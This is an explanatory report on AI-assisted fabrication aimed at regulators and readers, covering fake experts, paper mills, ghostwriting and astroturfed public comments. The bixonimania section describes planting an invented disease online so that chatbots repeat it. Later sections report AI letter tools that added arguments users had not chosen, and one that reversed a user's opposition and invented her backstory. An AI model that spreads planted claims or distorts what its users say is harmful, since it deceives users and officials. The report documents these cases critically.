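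Whether an expert is imaginary or merely unqualified makes little difference to the reader. If she expects a qualified expert to be right 90 percent of the time, but a third of the experts in these articles know nothing and are right half the time, her confidence in any one of them should fall to about 77 percent.

A real person with false credentials is harder to expose than an invented one, because he can take a journalist's call. Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* mentions two commentators whom the publication had contacted. One did not exist, and the other declined to share credentials or other proof. Fraudsters can also use a real expert's reputation without permission. Paid adverts on Facebook misused the names of Karen Finerman, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, and other prominent people in finance.

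### Writers who do not exist

Unlike invented experts, who comment for free, invented freelance journalists seek a fee, and collecting it can expose them. In August 2025, Tobitt reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that several publications had taken down work by "Margaux Blanchard". The byline had appeared in six American and British publications, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. The *Wired* article, about couples who married in online spaces such as the game Minecraft, quoted several people who do not appear to exist.

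*Wired* later admitted that it had not fact-checked the article properly, Tobitt writes in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Its editors became suspicious when the writer could not supply the details their payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. One of them then ran the article through two AI detectors, but both classified it as probably written by a human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. The *Mississippi Free Press* caught another fake author when the name on an invoice did not match the byline, Press Gazette reports.

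Business Insider had published two articles by "Blanchard". It later deleted at least 34 articles under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. Many were personal essays, which suit a fabricator because an editor can hardly check what happened in a stranger's marriage. The obvious motive is the fee. It is uncertain how much of the writing AI did, especially since either the detectors misjudged *Wired*'s article or a person wrote it.

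Fabricators who own the publication don't have to deceive an editor or explain an invoice. *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, published in November 2026 by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a company run by three Australian brothers. They had bought dozens of legitimate news publications that readers already trusted. The company then published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with made-up credentials. When the news site Futurism asked about the personas, the company deleted dozens of profiles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It kept publishing AI-written stories, some under "editorial team" bylines and others under the names of real people, at a faster rate than those people could have written them.

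None of these writers seems to have been trying to move a market, but four others may have been. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Press Gazette questioned whether four freelance finance writers were real after they had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in *Forbes*, *HuffPost* and elsewhere. If they are fake, the scheme looks much like the paid articles on Seeking Alpha, with an imaginary author in place of a bribed one. But the accusation is only that the writers do not exist, and it would take further evidence to link them to someone who held the coins and sold at a profit.

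### Papers with no research behind them

In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) looked for machine-written research by searching Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They found 227 papers containing at least one of the phrases. After reading them, they judged 139 suspect because the authors had apparently used a model without saying so.

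Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals that the main academic indexes leave out, 19 were in indexed journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. The researchers class 57 percent as "policy-relevant", meaning they dealt with health, the environment or computing. Computing is the largest of the three, and without it the share falls to about a third. The 20 health papers turned up at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, so a journal that retracts such a paper will not remove every copy.

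Haider and colleagues warn of "evidence hacking", their term for a coordinated and malicious effort to manipulate the evidence that a society relies on, but they did not catch anyone doing it. Their search could find only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases, which someone forging a study for a regulator would presumably delete. The 139 papers are therefore a poor guide to how many skilled forgeries exist.

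Most people who buy fake papers seem to want a job or a promotion. They can go to a paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless research papers for sale. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) explains the temptation with a game. Five players have $10 each, and whatever they pay into a pot grows by half before they share it equally. If everyone pays in $10, each gets back $15, a profit of $5. If one player keeps his $10, the other four put in $40, the pot grows to $60, and everyone receives $12. The player who kept his money makes $12 and the others make $2 each, so the group's total profit drops from $25 to $20. Buying a paper is like keeping the $10, because the buyer gets the rewards of science without contributing to it. The buyer may get a post that would otherwise have gone to an honest candidate.

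Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined lists of papers that experts suspected of coming from mills. This gave them 32,786 articles. They compared how fast these were multiplying with the growth of science as a whole, of retractions, and of articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers mostly report problems with published research:

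| | Doubling time | Growth over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific articles | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Suspected paper mill articles | 1.5 years | 16 times |

The researchers acknowledge that part of the growth may come from people looking harder. The total is also still small compared with the more than 5.6 million articles published in 2020 alone. But experts think that most mill papers remain undetected, and the researchers expect journals to retract only about a quarter of the suspected ones.

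The study is better evidence of how mills get their papers accepted. PLOS ONE, a large journal, names the editor who handled each article. Richardson and colleagues looked for editors who had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or that drew PubPeer comments, than chance would explain. Using these tests and links between the editors, they flagged 45 people, a quarter of one percent of the journal's editors. Those 45 had handled 1.3 percent of its articles but 30 percent of the articles it retracted. More than half had also written articles that it retracted. Among 2,213 articles with duplicated images, the researchers found that those sharing an image tended to come out around the same time and from the same publishers. This suggests that mills place papers in batches, with help from inside the journals.

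An Indian business called ARDA openly offers such placement. Its website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication, and the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped several of these journals, ARDA took them off its list and added others. An article on roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal about HIV care. The client is paying for the journal's name, which someone counting publications may check without opening the article.

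Nobody knows how big the paper mill trade is. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years, earning the mills tens of millions of dollars annually. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* puts the number of fake publications at hundreds of thousands a year. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* reports estimates that from 2 to 46 percent of the manuscripts journals received between 2019 and 2021 came from mills.

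Much of this growth came before ChatGPT. Only about 2 percent of the articles with duplicated images date from 2022 or later. AI has since made the mills' work cheaper. A journal editor reports in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that the mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare articles and now also have AI write them. According to *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, the mills take data from public databases, run a standard analysis and have a model write the introduction and discussion. Singer (2025) points out in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of a fake is approaching zero while peer review remains expensive.

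Mill papers mostly add noise to the literature, because people who buy a paper for their careers do not much care what it concludes. A company's ghostwriters bias the literature in one direction, because the company wants conclusions that defend its product. In principle a company could use the same brokers to place a paper with the conclusion it wants, but Richardson and colleagues did not look for such cases.

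### Real scientists, hidden authors

Monsanto got its preferred conclusion into a journal without using AI or inventing a scientist. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review which concluded that the company's weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The three named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, were real scientists. But emails that emerged from a lawsuit in 2017 indicate that Monsanto employees wrote the review, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). In one email, an employee planning a later paper suggested saving money by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that they had handled the 2000 review the same way.

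A Monsanto employee had hoped the review would become "'the' reference" on the safety of Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, according to Undark (2025). Other publications cited it 614 times, placing it in the top 0.1 percent of articles on glyphosate. The scholars Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found that people kept citing it without criticism after the emails came out. The journal retracted it only in November 2025, after Kaurov and Oreskes complained. The editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had brought the matter to him before.

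His main objection was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. He also criticised it for relying on the company's unpublished cancer studies when others existed. Nestle quotes another passage from his notice, about payment the authors had not disclosed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists and that regulators worldwide consider glyphosate safe. Williams's college had earlier found no evidence that he broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Borgert, Abdollahi and other toxicologists argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reinstate the article.

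The ghostwriting hid who had chosen the evidence, which a regulator needs to know in order to discount a company's case. A ghostwritten review can still be right, so the retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency says its new assessment will not rely on the article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). By June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more glyphosate papers over similar claims. Kaurov told Retraction Watch that he thinks these papers mattered more to regulators than the retracted one (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026).

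A company could now have a model draft such a review in an afternoon. But Monsanto had already saved money by drafting in-house, and it still needed respected toxicologists to sign, which can be expensive. *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*, published by The Disinformation Chronicle, reports that in 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette industry's lobby group, paid one scientist $30,077 for a paper that appeared in the same journal. A company would not have to pay an invented toxicologist, but he could not answer a regulator's questions at a hearing, and someone would probably try to meet him within 25 years.

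In March 2025, Cohler, Legates and colleagues instead advertised that AI had written their climate paper, *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*. They listed Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author. The paper disputes that humans are responsible for global warming. Supporters promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by an AI, and one blog post about it drew more than a million views, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*. A copy is in the Alaska legislature's online document store.

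AFP's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial* reports that experts objected that the paper relied on contested references and that naming an AI as its author did not make it neutral. The human authors called an AFP article on the paper a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demanded a retraction and an apology, according to Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*.

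The critics are right about neutrality, because whoever instructs a model can steer what it writes. But the paper is signed and discloses the model, so it is hard to class as covert rent-seeking even if its science is bad. The paper suggests that some readers now treat an AI as an expert in its own right. If so, a fabricator may gain more by getting a claim into a chatbot's answers than by inventing a professor.

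### The eye disease that chatbots believed in

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids and came from the blue light of screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Preprints are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clues they left that the disease was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funding came partly from the "Galactic Triad", and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

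In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers appeared when people asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light without naming the disease. New models take months to train, so the chatbots that answered so soon probably found the material through web searches.

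The preprints also fooled three researchers at an institute in India, who cited them as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references without checking them. The journal retracted the paper only after journalists at *Nature* asked about it, AI Central reports.

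Two years later, ChatGPT still gave inconsistent answers. It described the disease to *Nature* as probably made up, but a few days later described it as real, according to Futurism. OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. The number of patients who heard of bixonimania from a chatbot is unknown. A viral thread put it at 40 million, but AI Central traced that figure to OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

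The experiment was unusually easy for the fabricators because nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before, so a chatbot looking it up found only their material. A false claim about glyphosate would have to compete with thousands of other pages. The technique should work best for new names, such as those of a new ailment, ingredient or brand. Sellers often have new names to promote, and a company selling blue-light glasses, for example, could have profited from bixonimania.

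There is much less evidence of anyone doing this for money. The scheme is plausible and the motive is obvious, but hardly any cases have been documented. FeedBagel's *Researchers Create Fake Disease to Test AI Detection* describes a marketer's two-month experiment with an invented brand, in which the marketer reported that AI search engines repeated misinformation about it. That was another test, and the summary gives little detail. EU DisinfoLab mentions that Claude cited websites from the Pravda network several times, but that network is linked to the Kremlin and has political aims. Fake experts quoted in newspapers could also influence chatbots, since a chatbot that searches the web may find those articles.

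### Mistakes that nobody wanted

Many false references in technical documents are accidents. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking tools, estimated that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 probably contain invalid AI-generated references. Consultants make the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited research papers that did not exist.

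Even people who ought to know better publish quotations invented by AI. Peter Vandermeersch, who held a senior role concerned with journalism and society at the publisher Mediahuis, used AI for his newsletter without checking its output. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of his 53 posts contained invented quotations, and that Mediahuis suspended him. He had nothing to gain from misquoting commentators who could read what he attributed to them.

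A false reference in a consultant's report may mislead the official who reads it, but the consultant did not choose the error to push her towards a particular decision and would usually have preferred a real source. The official can also catch the error by looking up the reference. A ghostwritten review can pass that check because its references may all be real.

The largest numbers therefore concern career fraud and carelessness. Evidence of AI-assisted fabrication for commercial gain comes mainly from newsrooms, where fake experts appeared about 1,000 times, mostly to raise search rankings. For technical documents written to sway a regulator, the strongest case here is Monsanto's, which predates generative AI by two decades. Companies may not have tried this with AI, or they may not have been caught yet. The glyphosate review's real authorship took 17 years and a lawsuit to come out, and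 at that pace a machine-written equivalent from 2024 would surface in 2041.

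## How do fabricated comments and supporters reach regulators?

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sought public comments on a plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received a record of more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

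The largest US broadband companies, which wanted the net neutrality rules repealed, jointly paid for nearly half of the fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). They worked through lead-generation firms, which normally collect the details of likely customers for advertisers, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*. The Republic's *NY AG* reports that they spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, 8.5 million fake comments used the names and personal information of real people without their consent.

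A college student who supported net neutrality cheated too, using an automated script to submit seven million comments, according to the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They note that the flood was easy to detect because only 6 percent of all the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total.

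None of this required generative AI. Most of the 49 cents presumably paid for finding names and running the campaign, so AI would have saved the broadband companies little money. But it could have hidden the duplicates by rewording each comment.

The FCC repealed the rules that year. Its chairman had proposed the repeal, so the fake comments probably helped him justify it more than they persuaded him. In 2023 three of the lead-generation firms agreed to pay $615,000, about a seventh of what the campaign had cost. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) criticizes the attorney general for not naming the broadband companies that had hired the firms.

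### What supporters are worth

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments. Many other governments hold similar consultations. Officials use them to learn about costs they have overlooked and, less formally, to find out how people feel. They will discount a comment from a company or a lobbyist, but not a letter from a pensioner worried about her heating bill.

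At the 2017 price, 20,000 comments would cost about $10,000. A manufacturer that expects to lose $5 million from a rule would profit from buying them if they raised the chance of defeating it by more than 0.2 percentage points. The people who would benefit from the rule may have more at stake in total but much less each. If it would save two million residents $5 each in medical bills, they would gain $10 million in total, but hardly anyone will spend an evening writing a comment to save $5. Many consultations therefore attract few genuine comments, and a modest number of fakes can outnumber them.

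### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30 percent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

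A California air board rejected proposed rules by seven votes to five after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them from a single campaign. Items on its agenda usually get fewer than ten comments. Public records obtained by the *Los Angeles Times* show that the messages came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the investigation.

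Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. In a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, he said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Klink runs his own firm and is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost.

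The district's staff found some of the messages odd. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from the same CiviClick email address but had different people's names on them, although software that sends letters on behalf of real supporters could also produce that pattern.

Staff then wrote to 172 of the people whose names were on the messages to ask whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about the one in their name.

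The three denials among five replies are decent evidence that some people had not knowingly sent the messages in their names, but they give almost no indication of how many. The sample is tiny, and the people who replied may not be typical. The false share of the 172 messages could be anywhere from just under 2 percent, if all 167 people who did not reply had sent theirs, to 99 percent, if none had. Someone might ignore an email from an air quality agency because she has never heard of it, or because she has already told it what she thinks. The agency drew no firm conclusion.

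CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted responded. That rate may be possible among people who had already signed up to support causes.

Clevinger also denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The *Los Angeles Times* had written that it was unclear how the campaign used AI. The district told Planning Magazine, for its article *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that an internal review of language patterns and metadata had made staff suspicious, but it did not definitively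 conclude that AI had written the messages. The evidence does not establish either claim in the reprint's headline, that AI wrote the comments or that it swayed the decision.

The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the agency's spokeswoman could not comment. Klink had a strong incentive to exaggerate in a sponsored article. In a more modest statement to the newspaper, he called the campaign part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

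Board members also had legal reasons to hesitate. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and in the weeks before the vote a US attorney warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost. The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides, so either the emails or the threatened lawsuit could have decided the outcome, even with a small influence.

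Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, the groups say it is not known who funded the campaign, whose identities it used without consent or whether anyone broke the law. State lawmakers made a similar request in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case.

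In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, part of another CiviClick campaign, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area disowned comments opposing air quality rules. Those comments had come from a campaign run by Speak4, a firm that also advertises AI. It is not clear whether AI wrote the messages in either place.

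### Campaigns with no sign of AI

In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Some were in the names of dead people. Reporters tried to reach dozens of the other supposed senders, and in five cases people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comment, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Bloomberg also asked more than two dozen firms and groups that backed the proposal, and none said it knew who was behind the comments.

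Each of these comments copied one of five templates word for word. This makes it less likely that AI wrote them, since a language model can easily vary the text. They failed to make the proposal look popular, because more than 30,000 comments opposed it.

In a smaller case in Ohio, the side that the suspect comments favoured won. The state's Power Siting Board was considering Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. SEJ's *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (2026) reports that a vice president of the developer found at least 34 public comments from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. When journalists checked the names in online directories, they could confirm only one, and an email to that person bounced, according to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*.

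The board denied the permit in March 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspect comments but said there was substantial opposition without them. The developer disputes how strong that opposition was. After it removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments, nearly half of the remaining ones from nearby towns supported the project, by its own count.

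Local politics probably mattered more. The board's staff had first recommended approval because one of three townships was neutral. One of that township's trustees then changed his mind, the trustees voted two to one against the project, and the staff reversed their recommendation. Nobody has reported that AI wrote any of the comments, and one person could write 34 short messages in an afternoon.

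The largest of these bot campaigns required no writing. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that the health department judged 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, to have come from bots. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have made 81 percent of respondents appear to oppose the restrictions, when 80 percent of the remaining respondents were in favour.

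The flagged responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, and all but two of them answered only three questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). A simple script could have produced them, although some newspaper coverage called the senders "AI bots". The department caught the responses because many were copies, sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses, and because they did not follow the path that a person filling in the form would take. It excluded them, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The researchers could not check the department's method or establish who had sent the responses. They thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted that the tobacco industry had organised mass submissions before.

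### Letters that a company's tool wrote

AI had a much clearer role in the European Union's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules. The consultation drew about 88,000 responses in a month, while such consultations typically get fewer than 1,000. Two Dutch broadcasters analysed more than 65,000 of the responses and concluded that AI had written 22,500 of them entirely. Most of these came from a tool run by the cigarette company Philip Morris International, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the French group National Committee Against Smoking.

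Posters in tobacco shops, emails to customers and advertisements led people to the tool under the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice", with Philip Morris named only in small print. Users answered a few questions about whether they smoked and what mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person reply for them to submit. Only one of the eleven concerns they could choose from favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added an argument against regulation that the user had not chosen.

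The people who sent these replies seem to have been real, and many smokers presumably do oppose stricter rules. Campaigns have long given supporters ready-made letters, but officials can recognise a form letter and count it as one organisation's case with many signatures. The tool reworded the company's arguments for each user, so they looked like opinions that thousands of people had reached separately. Officials then face the same problem as with ten reports altered by one fabricator.

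Torbidoni (2026) reports that Philip Morris said it was "committed to facilitating participation" and accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit views they disliked. According to Dutch News' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*, the Dutch advertising watchdog objected that the company owned and paid for the text generator, and ruled that the statements were still commercial even though they were presented as a call for public consultation.

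Estimates for the Netherlands vary slightly. Dutch News puts the AI-written share of Dutch responses at 71 percent. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated* (2026) reports that nine in ten Dutch-language responses came from the company's system, but this probably means nine in ten of the AI-written ones.

A separate EU consultation, on tobacco taxes, attracted thousands of mostly anonymous pro-industry responses in its final hours. Some used the names of public health experts, and officials believe those responses were fake. A European Commission official suspected coordination but did not say who was behind it, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*. It is unknown whether AI wrote any of the responses.

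An American tool went further and reversed what a user had written. Neighbors for Strong Communities, which supports Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., has a website that helps people write to California's attorney general asking him to drop a 12-state lawsuit against the deal. Rachel Antell, an archival producer, tried to use it to oppose the merger. The site's AI turned her text into a letter of support and invented a life story for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

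This was one test by a critic, and anyone who read the finished letter before sending it would have noticed the change. The number of people who have sent such letters is unknown. The group does not disclose its donors but denies that Paramount funds it directly.

### Can legislators tell the difference?

Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians treat machine-written letters differently from human ones. In 2020 they had students write left-wing or right-wing letters to legislators on six issues. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply. They reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a letter that looked robotic or made no sense.

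They report for Brookings that the AI-written letters received replies about two percentage points less often overall. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI-written letters did slightly better on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and worse on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, but by only about four points.

With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, a gap of two points is too large to be chance, so something about GPT-3's letters put some offices off. Some of the letters contained obvious mistakes, including one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." A model from 2026 would rarely make that error, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

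The students' letters were not from real constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fabricated letter. Its main finding is that a machine could replace human writers with almost no drop in replies. It does not show that the letters changed anyone's mind. An office may send an acknowledgement to everyone who writes, whether or not the legislator sees the letter, and a reply commits the legislator to much less than a vote does.

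### Do regulators count comments?

In theory, a fake comment that only adds to the total should have no influence on American federal rulemaking. The law that governs rulemaking, the Administrative Procedure Act, focuses on the arguments in comments and does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, make this point in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). An agency following this approach would treat 8.5 million copies of a few texts as a few arguments.

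But the law does not stop officials from noticing a large number of comments, and the boards in California and Ohio were not federal agencies. The California board has elected and appointed members, who may well worry about angry voters. The number of comments matters more when a decision depends partly on what people want. In Ohio, the regulators had to decide whether the solar farm served the public interest, and they considered the strength of local opposition as part of that question.

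Journalists also notice the number of comments. Until September 2026, when the government fixed the form, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's main comment website, could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. A fabricator seeking press coverage therefore needed neither a language model nor a list of names. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

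Large comment totals are also becoming more common. Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of controversial proposals account for much of this. The rise began long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the main cause.

The number of comments on a proposal used to be informative because writing one took effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on some friction, and asked how he would know what matters to the public if AI reduced the effort to zero. His worry applies even when every comment is genuine. For example, a rule might cost 300 people $500 each and another 20,000 people $5 each. If writing a letter takes an hour, which people value at $20, only the 300 write. If a website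 cuts the effort to a minute, worth about 33 cents, writing becomes worthwhile for all 20,300, and the official can no longer tell from the total how many people have a lot to lose.

Fabricated comments can still mislead an agency that weighs arguments instead of counting comments, because people also send evidence. A landlord who writes that an electrician quoted her $14,000 to rewire her building for heat pumps is giving the agency evidence about costs that it should consider. If she does not exist, the agency has a false fact as well as a false supporter. A model can easily invent such personal details, as Antell discovered, without the expertise needed to forge a scientific study. None of these cases shows a regulator changing a rule because of invented testimony. But fabricators could already buy comments for 49 cents each in 2017, so AI may help them more at agencies that read the comments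 than at agencies that count them.

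## What does the economic model of AI-enabled rent-seeking show?

Fabricated evidence makes people less sure of genuine evidence too, which changes how much the next fabrication is worth. In *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, Zhang and Zhang put this feedback into a short economic model. Their equations don't support their conclusions that rent-seeking settles at a steady level and that a tax lowers that level. In the simplest version of the model, the steady level is a tipping point, and society moves away from it towards either fully reliable or completely unreliable information. Other versions can make it stable, but a tax still does not lower it.

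### How the model works

Time passes in rounds, and in each round every rent-seeker chooses how much effort to spend on rent-seeking. The average effort in one round affects how reliable information is in the next:

*S*(t+1) = *S*(t) + γ − δ*R*(t) + ε(t).

A rent-seeker who puts in effort *R* receives a benefit of

β*R*(1 − *S*) + Δ*B*

and pays a cost of *cR*². Society as a whole loses

φ*R*² + ψ(1 − *S*)².

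| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *S* | Transparency level, from 0 (information is worthless) to 1 (fully reliable) |
| *R* | Effort spent on rent-seeking |
| γ | How much generative AI raises transparency each round |
| δ | How much one unit of average effort lowers transparency |
| ε | A random shock that averages zero, such as a sudden change of policy |
| β | How well traditional rent-seeking pays |
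| Δ*B* | The extra gain or loss from rent-seeking that AI brings |
| *c* | How expensive effort is |
| φ | How much society loses from wasted effort |
| ψ | How much society loses from unreliable information |

For example, if transparency (*S*) is 0.5, γ is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and average effort is 0.4, AI adds 0.1 to transparency and rent-seekers take away 0.2, so the next round starts at 0.4.

The term β*R*(1 − *S*) is the benefit from traditional information rents, such as those from withholding data. It shrinks as *S* rises because people can find the facts elsewhere. Δ*B* covers newer methods, such as fabrication. Cost rises with the square of effort, so twice the effort costs four times as much.

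Generative AI therefore has two opposing effects in the model. It improves information through γ, which reduces traditional rents, and it may make fabrication more profitable through Δ*B*. Zhang and Zhang present this dual effect as a result of their analysis, but they built both effects into their equations as assumptions.

The assumption about γ is also odd if taken literally. Nothing else in the model raises transparency on average, so transparency could only have stayed the same or fallen before generative AI. γ makes more sense if it includes the work of auditors, journalists and others who check information.

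Transparency stays the same from one round to the next, leaving shocks aside, when the improvement equals the damage. This means γ = δ*R*, so the steady level of rent-seeking is

*R*\* = γ/δ.

The steady level of transparency, *S*\*, is whatever value of *S* leads rent-seekers to choose that much effort.

### A worked example

Zhang and Zhang do not give a formula for Δ*B*, so readers cannot calculate *S*\* from their paper alone. They give no numerical example of the steady state either. The calculations from here to the account of their simulation are not in the paper, but use its equations with invented numbers, at first without the AI term Δ*B*.

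Let β and *c* both be 1, δ be 0.5 and γ be 0.1. The steady level of rent-seeking is then 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

A rent-seeker gains *R*(1 − *S*) and pays *R*². A little more effort adds 1 − *S* to his benefit and 2*R* to his cost, per unit, so he stops when the two are equal:

*R* = (1 − *S*)/2.

He chooses an effort of 0.2 when *S* is 0.6, so *S*\* is 0.6. (He could also worry about how his effort affects later rounds. But with 100 rent-seekers, a whole extra unit from one of them lowers *S* by only 0.005, so it is reasonable to let him ignore this, as Zhang and Zhang do.)

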